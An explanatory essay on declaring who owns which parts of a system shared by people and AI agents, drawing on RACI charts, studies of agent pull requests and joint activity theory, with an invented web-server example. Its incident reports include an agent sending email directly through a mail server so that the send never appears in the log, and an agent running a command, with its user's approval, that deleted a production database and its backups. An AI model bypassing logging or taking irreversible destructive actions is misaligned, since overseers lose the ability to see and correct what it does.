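# Declaring who owns which parts of a system shared by people and AI agents

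## Why permissions do not settle who should act

People increasingly share computer systems with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can run commands, change settings and schedule work without a person approving each step. When a person and an agent can both change a system, it needs to be clear who looks after which part. One way to make this clear is an ownership declaration, a record open to both that lists who looks after each function, such as updates, scheduled jobs or backups. The declaration is meant to let an agent leave a task to whoever owns it, even when the agent could do the task itself. The practice has no settled standard. Its parts come from older fields, including project management, research on teamwork and the automation of large computer systems, and direct tests on AI agents are recent.

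### Two emails at 6:30

*Cron Jobs Will Silently Rot Without Active Maintenance* (openclaw-max, 2026) describes a user who received two versions of the same morning email on February 18, 2026. An older scheduled job prompted an AI agent to compose and send the email, and it had kept running after a newer script began producing one too. Both ran at 6:30, and neither had any information about the other. The emails differed in format and quality. The agent sent its message directly through the mail server, bypassing the system's log of sent mail, so anyone who checked the log would have found only one email.

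This is one practitioner's own log of a single morning, and the harm was small. Better evidence that agents repeat existing work comes from open-source software, where contributors propose changes as "pull requests" that a project's maintainers accept or reject. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, analyzed an existing dataset of 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and examined 600 rejected ones by hand. They classed 142 of the 600 (about 23%) as duplicates, meaning a maintainer had pointed to another pull request that already made the same change. Only abandonment without any real review was more common, with 228 cases.

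The 23% is a rough guide. The study does not record whether the other pull request came from a person or an agent. Some of the duplicates also seem to have been closed as housekeeping, rather than because the submitter was unaware of other work. For example, a maintainer closed one because a later request combined several related changes. But some of the 228 unreviewed requests may have been duplicates that nobody labeled. Better programming alone would probably not remove the problem, since an agent can write a correct change that somebody else has already written. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found observable technical failures behind only 126 of 353 rejected agent pull requests (35.7%). Ehsani and colleagues recommend that agents get better at identifying existing or ongoing work before they submit their own.

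### Ownership and permission

A *domain* is a function of a system that one party can look after as a whole, such as security updates or backups. Others expect the domain's *owner* to keep it in its intended state, and they leave that work to the owner. An owner may be a person, a team, an AI agent or an ordinary program. *Permission* is what a party is technically able or allowed to do, whether or not the work is its responsibility. An *ownership declaration* is a record, readable by every party, that names the owner of a domain. Companies already keep something similar for their staff in RACI charts, which mark who is Responsible, Accountable, Consulted and Informed for each task. *Deference* means leaving a matter to its owner, and telling the owner about any problem, when one could act oneself.

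Permission and ownership vary independently, which gives four cases:

| | Owns the domain | Does not own the domain |
|---|---|---|
| **May act** | Does the work | Could do the work, but should leave it to the owner and report problems |
| **May not act** | Should do the work, but needs permission first or must pass the domain on | Leaves the work alone because it has no choice |

An owner without permission usually finds out quickly, because the first attempt to do the work produces an error. A party with permission but without ownership gets no error, because the permission system checks only whether the account may perform the operation. In the email case, both programs had permission to send mail, and both sent it.

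*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a broader version of this difficulty. According to the paper, current agents mainly work out what to do and how to do it once they have a task. Those abilities do not settle the earlier question of whether to act at all, or instead to ask, monitor, defer or deliberately refrain. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

One might reply that narrower permissions would solve the problem, since nobody else needs to defer if only the owner can touch a domain. The best-known accident of this kind partly supports that reply. Alexey Grigorev, who founded the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, lost his production database in early 2026 while working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He used Terraform, a tool that builds servers and databases from a written description and keeps a "state file" listing what it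 has already built. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explained that he had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore planned about a hundred new resources where he expected five or six. The agent, running in a mode that skips permission checks, had begun to create them before he could stop it.

The serious damage happened during the cleanup. Grigorev told the agent to leave production alone and delete only the new resources. He then brought over an archive containing the real state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder. When the agent suggested deleting everything in one command, he agreed, not realizing that "everything" now included production. The command deleted the database and its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, had kept a copy and took 24 hours to make it available to him.

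The agent had permission throughout, first from the mode Grigorev had chosen and then from his explicit approval. At the start, it lacked a record of what already existed. An ownership declaration might have helped with that, but it is hard to say that it would have prevented the final command, which a person approved because he was mistaken about what a folder contained. Grigorev concludes that access should be restricted, so that an agent working on development has no path to production. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, notes that Claude Code has settings that make it ask before certain actions, but that some programmers prefer to let it make more decisions without asking because this saves time.

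Where an agent has no reason to act in a domain, removing its access is surely better than relying on its restraint. But access is rarely as easy to divide as work. Administrator rights on a server typically cover all of its functions, and splitting them takes effort. Grigorev judged separate cloud accounts excessive for a project run by one person and instead kept a single account, adding deletion protection and an independent nightly backup. It can also be useful to give a second party access to a domain it does not own, for example so that it can step in when the owner is away. Nor do narrower permissions ensure that someone does a job everyone has neglected.

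### Duplication, conflict and gap

The email case is an example of *duplication*, in which two parties do the same work, each unaware of the other or not taking the other's work into account. A *conflict* arises when two parties push the same thing toward different states. A *gap* is a domain that nobody looks after, often because each party believes another does.

Duplicated work can turn into conflict. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. The agents worked well in parallel while there were many separate failing tests, since each could take a different one. Then they started to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which was in effect one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed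 it, and overwrote the others' changes. The agents already had a way to claim tasks, but it helped only after Carlini divided the kernel's files so that different agents met different bugs. This is some reason to define a domain as something one party can look after as a whole, because when someone claims an indivisible mass of work, others cannot tell what is left to do.

Security teams may face the same problem. Alspach (2026), in *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be ‘Very Ugly’*, reports a warning from James Robinson, Netskope's security chief, that six agents might all respond to one reported phishing email. This is a vendor executive's forecast and is not based on an actual incident.

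Conflicts often involve a *controller*, a program that repeatedly compares the actual state of something with its desired state and acts to close the difference. Suppose the desired state is three running copies of a web application. If one copy crashes, the controller counts two and starts another. It does the same if a person deliberately stops a copy, because the count is the same in both cases. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines, relies on such controllers. The method works well as long as the desired state is right. Facebook (2010) described an automated system that looked for invalid configuration values in a temporary store and replaced them with values from a permanent one. Staff then changed a value in the permanent store, and the system treated the new value as invalid. Every client tried to repair it from the permanent store, which held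 the same value, causing the company's worst outage in over four years. Ferreira observes that feedback explains how a system moves toward a given target, but not whether the system has the authority to act or should hold back.

On August 11, 2016, Reddit's engineers were upgrading ZooKeeper, which supplied information about the health of the site's servers. They first switched off the autoscaler, a program that used this information to manage the servers. According to byu-se's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, a university summary that quotes Reddit's own account, the package manager detected a manual change to the configuration and reversed it. The autoscaler came back on, read the half-migrated data and terminated many of the site's servers within 16 seconds. (The Register (2016) reported at the time that the package manager had restarted ZooKeeper, but the quoted account suggests it was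 the autoscaler.) Educative's *Outage Amplification* reports about 90 minutes of downtime and another 90 of degraded service.

Both the engineers and the package manager had permission to change that setting. The engineers needed to own it during the upgrade, but the package manager had no information about this. No AI agent was involved at Reddit. An agent could in principle do better, since it can read an explanation and ask a question. But it could also do the same thing as the package manager if it found an unexplained change and concluded that someone had made a mistake.

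Gaps are harder to notice than duplication, which leaves two results, or conflict, which leaves a setting that keeps changing back. A neglected domain may look fine for months. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes one. An engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, meant to wipe a secondary database server but wiped the primary one, removing around 300 gigabytes before stopping the command. When staff looked for the daily backups, the storage was empty. The backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been stopping with an error, and the receiving mail server had rejected its email warnings. Disk snapshots, another safeguard, were inactive on the database servers because staff assumed the other backup procedures were enough.

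The latest routine snapshot of the database, made to supply a test environment, was almost 24 hours old. By luck, an engineer had made another by hand about six hours before the accident, for unrelated testing, and restoring from that one limited the loss to about six hours of changes. GitLab still lost changes affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, and the site was down for about 18 hours. The company wrote that nobody had regularly tested the backups "because there was no ownership". Its list of repairs included technical fixes, such as monitoring and automated recovery tests, and assigning an owner for data durability. The failure had several causes, so we can't conclude that an owner would have prevented it. But regular tests, which nobody was responsible for, would very likely have exposed the empty storage.

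### Other meanings of "owner"

The word "owner" has at least three other meanings in writing about AI, and each can refer to a party other than the one that looks after a domain.

Some authors mean legal liability. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity system for agents whose "delegation" layer uses cryptography to tie an agent's actions to an accountable human. This link would help establish who must answer for a deleted database, but the agent could not use it to work out beforehand whether the backups were its job. In Grigorev's case, he holds himself responsible even though the agent ran the command.

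Ferreira uses "owner" for whoever keeps an agent running and can suspend it or shut it down, and "mandate" for the agent's authority to act for somebody. A software vendor might operate an agent whose mandate comes from a customer. Operational ownership of a domain is separate from both, because an agent can have a broad mandate from a customer whose staff are responsible for updates.

Ownership can also mean the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about tasks they had done with AI and found that respondents tended to disown work when they had merely approved the AI's suggestions. The survey was exploratory, with 52 complete responses, and the researchers describe their sample as biased toward heavy users of AI. One respondent barely understood some code made with AI, felt no responsibility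 for it, and expected to be annoyed at having to patch it later. That person may well own the code in the operational sense, if colleagues are counting on those patches.

### Maria's web server

A small invented case makes these distinctions easier to follow. Maria runs a website on a single web server, and she and an AI agent both have administrator rights on it. The server has four domains:

- Security updates, which replace software that has known weaknesses and sometimes require a restart.
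- The nightly backup, which copies the site's data to separate storage.
- Certificate renewal. The certificate lets browsers confirm that they have reached the real site, and it expires on a fixed date.
- The number of running copies of the web application. More copies can serve more visitors but use more memory.

All three failures can happen here without anyone exceeding their permissions. Maria and the agent might each schedule a nightly backup for the same hour, slowing the server. Maria might raise the number of running copies from two to four before a busy weekend, and the agent, finding little traffic on Friday night, might put it back to two. The certificate might expire because Maria assumed the agent would renew it, since it could, while the agent took the existing certificate as a sign that Maria was handling renewals.

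Work in one domain can also affect another. A security update that restarts the application briefly changes the number of running copies, and a careless observer could mistake this for a fault and try to repair it. Maria can shut the agent down whenever she likes, and her customers will complain to her if the site fails, but neither fact determines who installs Tuesday's update. Both accounts have the same rights, and nothing on the server records who is responsible for what.

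## Dividing the work with a responsibility chart

A RACI chart has a row for each task, a column for each party, and letters in the cells showing how each party takes part. Normally the parties are all people or departments, but on Maria's server one column would belong to an AI agent. People disagree about which letters an agent can hold.

### Filling in the letters

Smith and Erwin, in *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, a widely circulated training guide, give the letters these meanings:

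- **R**, Responsible: does the work. Several parties can share an R.
- **A**, Accountable: answers for the result, and can approve or veto.
- **C**, Consulted: gives input before a decision or action.
- **I**, Informed: hears about it afterwards, and may then have to do something.

A group can build a chart in five steps:

1. List the tasks, starting each with a verb such as "install" or "approve". Smith and Erwin recommend between ten and 25.
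2. List the parties. Roles work better than names, because the chart then stays valid when people change jobs.
3. Fill in the Rs, then the As, then the Cs and Is.
4. Check that each row has exactly one A and at least one R. In a row without an R, everyone may be waiting to approve the work or hear about it while nobody starts.
5. Send the chart to everyone listed on it and correct it.

Guides differ slightly on what to check for in each row. UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)* discourages more than one R and suggests a small "r" for helpers. NMSU's *RACI Matrix Quick Guide* (2026) accepts several Rs where people share the work, and recommends "usually" one A. Some variants add letters. RASCI adds Support, and CAIRO adds Omitted, for a party that stays out of the task.

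### Origins in earlier charts

McDaniel (2026), an adviser at the research company Gartner, dates RACI to the 1950s. The evidence for that date is stronger for the chart than for the four letters. In *Responsibility Charting in Corrections*, Gilmore and Nelson trace the format to an article by Alfred Larke on the "linear responsibility chart", probably published in 1954. They credit Robert Melcher with developing it in 1967 into a process for negotiating roles. Their article, written some time after 1976, uses R, A, C and I, but the A stands for "Approve". It is unclear who first combined the four letters, or when A came to mean Accountable. The change matters because an approver signs off on particular decisions, while an accountable person also answers for work that nobody brought to them.

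Gilmore and Nelson describe how the Michigan Department of Corrections used a responsibility chart after dividing its field services into three regions in October 1976. Staff listed 35 decisions. Nineteen regional and area managers and some central office staff then voted individually on who held which letter for each one. Ten participants thought the central office had to approve leases, although the reorganization was supposed to move such decisions to the regions. After discussion, the group agreed that area managers would prepare leases and regional administrators would approve them, without needing to inform the central office.

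The voting also revealed a misunderstanding that can cause gaps. Someone who believes they hold the A may wait for proposals, while colleagues who think that person holds the R wait for them to start. Maria and the agent were in a similar position over the certificate. She could try a small version of the Michigan exercise by writing down who she thinks handles each domain and asking the agent the same question before it sees her answers.

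The Michigan participants were enthusiastic, but one of the article's two authors was a deputy director of the department, and there was no comparison group. The case is good evidence that colleagues can disagree about routine decisions without realizing it, but weaker evidence that charts improve the work.

### A chart for Maria's server

Maria might divide the four domains like this:

| Task | Maria | Agent |
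|---|---|---|
| Keep security updates current | A | R |
| Make the nightly backup | A/R | I |
| Renew the certificate | A | R |
| Set the number of running copies | A/R | C |

She keeps the backup because she already has a job that makes it, and she tells the agent when it runs. She sets the number of copies because she knows when busy weekends are coming, but she asks the agent about recent traffic first. Every row has one A and one R, so the chart passes the check.

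Maria holds every A, so the agent can't use that letter to decide what to leave alone. It can use the R, which marks the party that looks after the work and is therefore the letter closest to ownership of a domain. This is a reason to allow only one R per row, a stricter rule than some of the guides set. If Maria and the agent both had an R for the nightly backup, the chart would pass Smith and Erwin's check, but the server could still end up with two backup jobs.

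"Keep security updates current" covers several kinds of work, however. Splitting it changes the letters:

| Task | Maria | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which updates to install | A/R | C |
| Install the chosen updates | A/I | R |
| Restart the server when an update needs it | A/R | C |

Under the single row, the agent could have restarted the site whenever it saw fit. Now it lists the available updates and their known problems, installs the ones Maria picks, and tells her which need a restart. She schedules the restart for a time when few visitors will notice.

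Under this split, the server can stay vulnerable even after the agent has finished its own row. Some updates have no effect until the server restarts, and Maria might miss the message after the agent installs one. To meet Smith and Erwin's minimum of ten tasks, Maria would have to divide the work further. That seems excessive for only two parties, since each new row can add another point where one has to wait for the other.

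### Whether an agent can be accountable

Most guidance allows an agent to hold an R but keeps the A for a person. McDaniel wants organizations to give AI a permanent place in the R column, but thinks a human must hold the A "for now", because an AI cannot explain a lapse in compliance to a board of directors. His example is a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, which the Financial Times attributed to Kiro, a coding agent. Amazon disputed this and blamed the human supervisors who had let Kiro's code into production. In McDaniel's reading, Kiro was responsible for the error and the supervisors were accountable for it.

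Other papers start from what an accountable party must be able to do. *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) adapts RACI to machines by giving the R to whatever caused an outcome and the A to a person or institution that knows what the machine does and can change it. It looks for an accountable party beyond the cause because nobody can reasonably punish a machine. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) allows an agent operating authority within set limits, but leaves people and institutions to accept residual risk, the danger that remains after precautions. It treats this as an assumption that fits current rules and does not rule out future laws giving AI systems legal personality.

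*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) is an exception. It proposes a chart in which a software mediator holds both R and A for detecting deadlocks, where agents are stuck waiting for one another. The chart also allows two As in the same row when two parties must sign. Because it is a proposal, it shows only that some designers are willing to assign the letters this way.

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, make a fuller case for including agents in accountability relationships. They draw on research about human institutions, where typically one party gives an account of its conduct, another questions it, and the questioner then reaches a judgment, which may bring a sanction. Software could do at least some of this. An agent that failed to renew a certificate could explain what happened, point to causes outside its control, and receive a better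 procedure. Cranefield and Oren also expect a rational agent to work harder on goals for which it may face sanctions. That depends on the agent being built to respond to sanctions, and their paper sets out a research agenda without testing it.

These positions can be reconciled. The agent could answer to Maria for last night's updates, while Maria answers to her customers. A RACI row has space for only one A, so it cannot show both relationships. Since the customers can get an apology or a refund from Maria but not from the agent, it makes sense to list her as the A and write the agent's duty to report to her into its instructions.

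A more serious objection is that Maria may then have to answer for things she cannot control. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, connect this worry to Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, share the concern, although their chart for a business agent makes only human roles accountable. They argue that a reviewer needs time, criteria, evidence, training and the authority to reject the work. Otherwise, the reviewer is "formally responsible but practically powerless". Smith and Erwin similarly hold in their older guide that authority must accompany accountability. The European Union's AI Act requires organizations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority,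 though Farrag and Saber point out that the Act does not class coding agents as high-risk.

Koch and Wellbrock's answer is reasonable, but it becomes harder to follow as an agent does more. Maria can review four updates a week but not hundreds of commands a day, so she would have to exercise her authority in other ways, such as setting limits in advance, checking results, and being able to stop the agent and undo its changes. Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that their framework still needs validation in practice.

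### What contracts and records add

Contracts often settle who is accountable before anyone draws a responsibility chart. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) reports a comparison in which two researchers independently read 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. Providers typically gave users rights in the tools' output and left them responsible for its correctness and legality, regardless of how much the agent had done by itself. Anthropic's terms, for example, capped the company's total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid. Treude thinks this arrangement suits closely supervised assistants, but is less sure about agents that make several changes without much oversight.

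Farrag and Saber next compared such terms with the tools' documented behavior. They archived 121 items, including 18 policy documents from seven providers and the documentation of four coding agents: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They then examined nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the finished code.

The clearest mismatch was at Cursor. Its terms make users responsible for evaluating any suggestion they use, but its documentation describes a feature that evaluates pull requests and approves those below a risk level the user has set. The user is still accountable (the A in the chart) but may never have seen the change. Across all four tools, Farrag and Saber found no documented record showing that a user did the checking the terms require. GitHub's audit log, for instance, records that someone submitted a review, but its listed fields don't show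 whether the review approved the change.

Of 18 checking mechanisms, 15 pause work until a check takes place. But according to the vendors, customers can turn on, turn off or sometimes bypass 13 of those 15. Requiring a click also doesn't prove that anyone read the change.

The study covers published documents, so it does not show what teams do in practice. Its claims that something is missing also need caution, since later readers refuted five of eight such claims from the first analysis. Still, the study adds a practical problem to the objection about powerless reviewers, which is that even a reviewer who did the job properly may have trouble showing it afterwards.

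### Evidence that clear roles help

*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) notes that tools like RACI do not build on a sophisticated scientific literature, but considers them useful for bringing out how people understand accountability.

The closest large body of evidence concerns role ambiguity, which is an employee's uncertainty about what their job requires. *Jackson and Schuler (1985) Revisited*, a meta-analysis by Tubre and Collins (2000), estimated a modest correlation of −0.21 between role ambiguity and job performance. People with less clear roles tended to perform somewhat worse, and the correlation corresponds to about 4% of the variation in performance. The estimate for role conflict, where a job makes incompatible demands, was only −0.07.

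The link may not be entirely causal either. Unclear roles could make people perform worse, but managers might instead be giving clearer instructions to their best staff. The research also measures whether employees understand their own jobs, not whether two parties agree on who makes the backup, and two employees can each be certain that the same duty is theirs.

No published trial appears to have compared teams of people and AI agents with and without a RACI chart. The case for using one with an agent is therefore an inference from human teams, where evidence for the chart is also thin.

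### How people want to divide work with agents

Surveys and interviews can at least show what people would put in the chart's cells. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 about 45 hypothetical tasks in nine areas of life. Each person saw one randomly chosen task from each area and rated how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

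In about 15% of the ratings, people wanted to hand over the entire task, and in 16% they wanted to hand over none of it. Roughly half of the ratings were "a moderate amount" or "a lot". On a scale from 0 to 4, travel had the highest average (2.40) and mental health the lowest (1.51), with workplace tasks at 1.96. People who trusted the AI more for a task also wanted it to do more of that task. Everyone in the sample had used AI before and 62% had a positive attitude toward it, so the general public might well be more reluctant.

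Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should work. Among 2,156 usable answers, 48% asked it to carry out the task and 66% asked for help or collaboration; some did both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps control, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for the user. That is fairly weak support for their conclusion, although people who didn't mention control may have taken it for granted. This suggests that whoever draws up a chart like Maria's should ask users about approval for each task, because they may not bring it up.

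Researchers at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) looked at the question from the side of management. Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, drew on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies in telecommunications, finance, manufacturing and law. They sort decisions by ambiguity, meaning how far the data leaves the answer open, and by risk, meaning the consequences of getting it wrong:

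| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **High ambiguity** | *Exploratory*: experiment with AI while people monitor it | *Strategic*: people lead and AI supports them |
| **Low ambiguity** | *Routine*: automate, with a person watching for patterns | *Consequential*: automate within limits, with people handling exceptions |

Their main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than fifty agents in early 2026. Before the company deploys an agent, it must name a business owner who is accountable for the results. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts, and a finance leader on the AI team supervised it day to day. This arrangement keeps accountability, the A in the chart, with a senior person and assigns supervision to someone with enough time and knowledge to do it, which partly addresses the objection about powerless reviewers.

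The researchers developed the matrix from interviews and do not test whether companies that use it make better decisions. Still, it offers a reason to split responsibility for Maria's updates. Installing an update she has already chosen is close to routine. Restarting the server follows a clear rule but interrupts visitors, so it is more consequential. Deciding whether to postpone a troublesome security update until after a busy weekend is ambiguous, and either choice could cause serious problems, so Maria should probably make that decision herself.

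### Using the chart while work is under way

A chart is a planning document, and colleagues make up for much of what it leaves out. They remember the meeting where they agreed on it, and they ask when something is unclear. Research on joint activity studies this continuing effort to coordinate. An agent that has only its current instructions may not even have seen the chart.

A RACI chart doesn't make anyone check it before acting. If Maria keeps hers in a spreadsheet on her laptop, the agent can still schedule a second backup, and the server will accept the command. A declaration in a file that the agent reads before starting work would at least give the agent the information.

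The chart also has no rule for work that nobody listed. Suppose the server's disk starts to fill with old log files. Maria and the agent might both delete them, including some that the other needed, or each might leave them alone until the disk is full. Gilmore and Nelson leave a cell blank when a party has no part in a decision, and they suggest a separate "don't know" mark. That mark helps with tasks on the chart, but log cleanup isn't one of them.

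Changing a letter in the chart does not transfer the work, either. If Maria moves the R for the nightly backup to the agent, her own scheduled job keeps running until she cancels it. If she cancels it before the agent has set up a replacement, the site gets no new backups in the meantime. The agent also needs to know where the backups are stored and how to restore them.

Finally, the letters do not expire. If Maria lets the agent set the number of running copies for one weekend while she is away, the chart will still show the agent's R on Monday unless someone removes it. Gilmore and Nelson recommend treating a finished chart as an agreement for a fixed period, after which the group meets to reconsider it. This is good advice, but someone has to remember the meeting, and NMSU lists failing to review and update the chart as a common mistake. An outdated chart looks the same as a current one,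 so an agent that follows it could leave the backups to someone who stopped making them months ago.

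## Keeping a division of work mutually understood

Maria and the agent can each be wrong about whether the other has read the chart or still remembers it. Joint activity theory, an account of how people coordinate while they work, covers such assumptions.

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), Klein, Feltovich and colleagues set out the theory by extending Herbert Clark's research on conversation, in which two people take turns, follow each other and repair misunderstandings without anyone directing them. They examined relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of high school football to see how far his account applied beyond conversation. The paper is mostly conceptual and draws more on cases than on experiments.

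### Criteria and requirements

An activity is joint if it meets two criteria:

- **Intention.** The parties intend to work together on something that neither would produce alone.
- **Interdependence.** What each party does depends on what the other does. Two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet.

To carry out a joint activity, the parties also need three things:

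- **Interpredictability.** Each can predict the other's actions reasonably well, including how long they will take.
- **Common ground.** They share the knowledge and assumptions that they rely on, such as each other's roles, routines, skills and current workload.
- **Directability.** Each can get the other to change course when conditions change.

These depend on the *Basic Compact*, a usually unspoken agreement to coordinate. It commits the parties to put aside some of their own short-term goals, to repair misunderstandings when they notice them, and to say so before dropping out. They have to keep renewing it. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn others that the usual expectations don't apply for now. Reddit's engineers needed a similar signal when they switched off the autoscaler.

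An unread or forgotten declaration can undermine each of these elements on Maria's server:

| | The agent has never read the declaration | Maria has forgotten the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| **Intention** | The agent treats the whole server as its own job | Maria thinks of the agent as a tool she uses now and then |
| **Interdependence** | It has no sign that its restarts affect someone else's work | She changes settings without wondering who relies on them |
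| **Interpredictability** | Maria expects it to renew the certificate, and it doesn't | The agent expects her to add copies before a busy weekend, and she doesn't |
| **Common ground** | Maria assumes the agent knows its duties | The agent assumes Maria knows hers |
| **Directability** | Her edits to the file have no effect on it | Its request for a decision reaches someone who doesn't think the decision is hers |
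| **Basic Compact** | It never agreed to anything | She stops making backups without a word, because she doesn't remember taking them on |

### The two-car convoy

Klein and colleagues illustrate the Basic Compact with a case they adapted from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Alice and Bob are leaving a party. Bob doesn't know the way home, but Alice does, and she is going to a place near his house. He can follow her car only if she drives more slowly than usual, avoids complicated shortcuts and doesn't leave him behind at a red light, so she needs to know that he is following.

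Suppose a friend arranges the convoy for them. The friend mentions to Alice that Bob will be behind her, but Bob isn't sure she agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she doesn't know the way and give up, and she would have to circle back to look for him. Or Bob may briefly take a wrong turn, and Alice may conclude that he now knows his way and drive home. Both conclusions are sensible given what each driver knows. If the two had spoken directly, Bob would have had less reason to doubt Alice, and each would have been obliged to signal the other before heading off alone.

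A declaration file can play the part of the friend. Maria writes in it that the agent renews the certificate, but the agent starts work in a folder that doesn't contain the file. What follows matches a pattern that Klein and colleagues call the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown:

1. Maria believes the agent knows that renewals are its job.
2. The agent doesn't know this, and doesn't know that it is supposed to.
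3. It therefore asks no questions about renewals.
4. Maria takes the lack of questions as a sign that it knows.

She explains later events in the same way. If a month passes without a renewal, she assumes the certificate isn't due yet. She may discover the mistake only when visitors' browsers start rejecting the site.

The duty to announce a departure matters just as much, because if Maria cancels her backup job without saying so, the agent will keep leaving the backups to her. An agent can also drop out without deciding to, for example because its password expires or someone changes its instructions. It may then be unable to give notice, so a promise to do so is not enough. A claim that lapses unless its holder renews it would cover such cases better.

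### When a record becomes common ground

Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, a chapter of his book *Using Language*, gives a more exact account of what it takes to share a piece of information. A fact *p* is common ground in a group if there is some basis *b* such that:

1. everyone in the group has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to everyone that everyone has this information;
3. *b* indicates that *p*.

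In his example, he and his son are on a beach, looking at a shell that lies between them. The scene is *b*, and *p* is the fact that there is a shell. Each can see the shell and can see that the other is looking at it.

Let *b* be Maria's declaration and *p* the fact that she owns the backups. A clearly written declaration meets the third condition. The first also requires the agent to have read the file and Maria to remember it. The second is the hardest to meet, because a file in a shared folder doesn't normally show either of them that the other has read it.

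Two parties can even agree without having common ground. Clark imagines that he and his son both believe he will be home at six. He believes it because of a note he left, which his son didn't read. His son believes it because of another note, which Clark never got. Their beliefs match, but neither has good reason to think the other shares his. Maria could get into this position by keeping a spreadsheet for herself and copying it into the agent's instructions in March. If she then edited the spreadsheet in June, the two records would differ, and nothing would alert her or the agent. It would be safer for both of them to read the same record.

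Klein and colleagues use Clark's "joint action ladder" to describe how far a message has got. The recipient has to attend to it, perceive what it contains, understand it and act on it. It is usually safe to infer a lower rung from a higher one, since somebody who acts on a message has probably read it, but the reverse is risky. A log entry showing that the agent opened the declaration is evidence only for the bottom of the ladder. If the agent replies that it will install updates and restart the server but leave the backup and its schedule to Maria, she has some evidence that it understood. Its behavior over the next few weeks will show whether it keeps to that division.

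A shared display, like a shared file, doesn't show whether someone has noticed what's on it. During a military exercise, someone entered an important event on a large screen meant to give everyone the same picture. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he radioed to point it out. The screen made the information available but removed the step in which the recipient would normally have replied. A dashboard of owners could likewise leave Maria unsure whether a colleague had noticed an entry.

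A misunderstanding can persist even after an acknowledgement. Gary was sending his colleague Dave to Vienna to repeat a talk, and he asked his assistant, Veronica, to give Dave "the presentation". She sent the slides, but Gary also meant the exercise handouts, which were in a separate file. Dave confirmed that he had received the material, which made Gary more confident that everything was in order. Gary discovered by chance that the handouts were missing the day before Dave's flight.

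Klein and colleagues doubt that a fuller report from Veronica would have helped, because she would have mentioned the handouts only if she had been unsure about them. They think Gary should have explained his purpose, which was for Dave to run the same session. The phrase "nightly backup" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean the database alone or the database and all the photographs users have uploaded. A stated purpose, such as "be able to restore the whole site as it was last night", is harder to misread. This is a good reason for a declaration to state each domain's purpose as well as its name.

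### Two owners and one reboot

All this checking takes effort, and strict ownership might make most of it unnecessary. Klein and colleagues call it parallel activity when two researchers each write half of a paper and join the halves at the end. The researchers hardly need to coordinate once they have agreed on the split. Maria and the agent could try to work this way by choosing domains that never affect each other.

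The trouble is that domains on the same server usually do affect each other. Suppose the agent owns security updates outright, including restarts, and Maria owns the nightly backup:

- At 02:50, Maria's backup starts.
- At 03:00, the agent finishes installing an update and reboots the server.
- At 03:20, the backup would have finished.

The reboot interrupts the backup ten minutes into its thirty-minute run and leaves an incomplete copy. Maria may not get an error message, because the program that would have sent it stopped along with the server. The agent correctly reports that the update succeeded. Both owners kept to their domains, so someone checking their actions against the declaration would find nothing wrong.

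*Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, has a simple notation that can express the missing rule, in which *A*₀ is the start of an activity *A* and *A*ₙ is its completion. If *B* is the backup and *R* the reboot, then *R*₀ must come after *B*ₙ. That night, the reboot started at 03:00 and the backup would have finished at 03:20. The rule connects two domains, so neither owner would necessarily think to write it down. Marking the agent as "Informed" about backups in a RACI chart would have helped only if Maria had told it the schedule beforehand and it had noticed the conflict with the reboot.

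Johnson and colleagues point out that a dependency also creates a need for monitoring. A party can either observe the situation or wait for a signal. Together with a fixed timetable, this gives Maria three options:

- **A fixed gap.** The agent never reboots before 04:00. This needs no communication, but it fails once the backup grows long enough to run past 04:00.
- **Observation.** The agent checks for a running backup before it reboots. This copes with a slow backup, but the check could miss one that is about to start.
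- **A signal.** The backup job leaves a marker when it finishes, and the agent waits for the marker. This keeps the order right, but a failed backup could hold up an urgent security update indefinitely. The agent would need a deadline after which it asks Maria what to do.

Each option brings back a little of the coordination that separate ownership was meant to remove, but this is only one rule about one part of the night. The clash is therefore a better reason to record where domains meet than to stop assigning owners.

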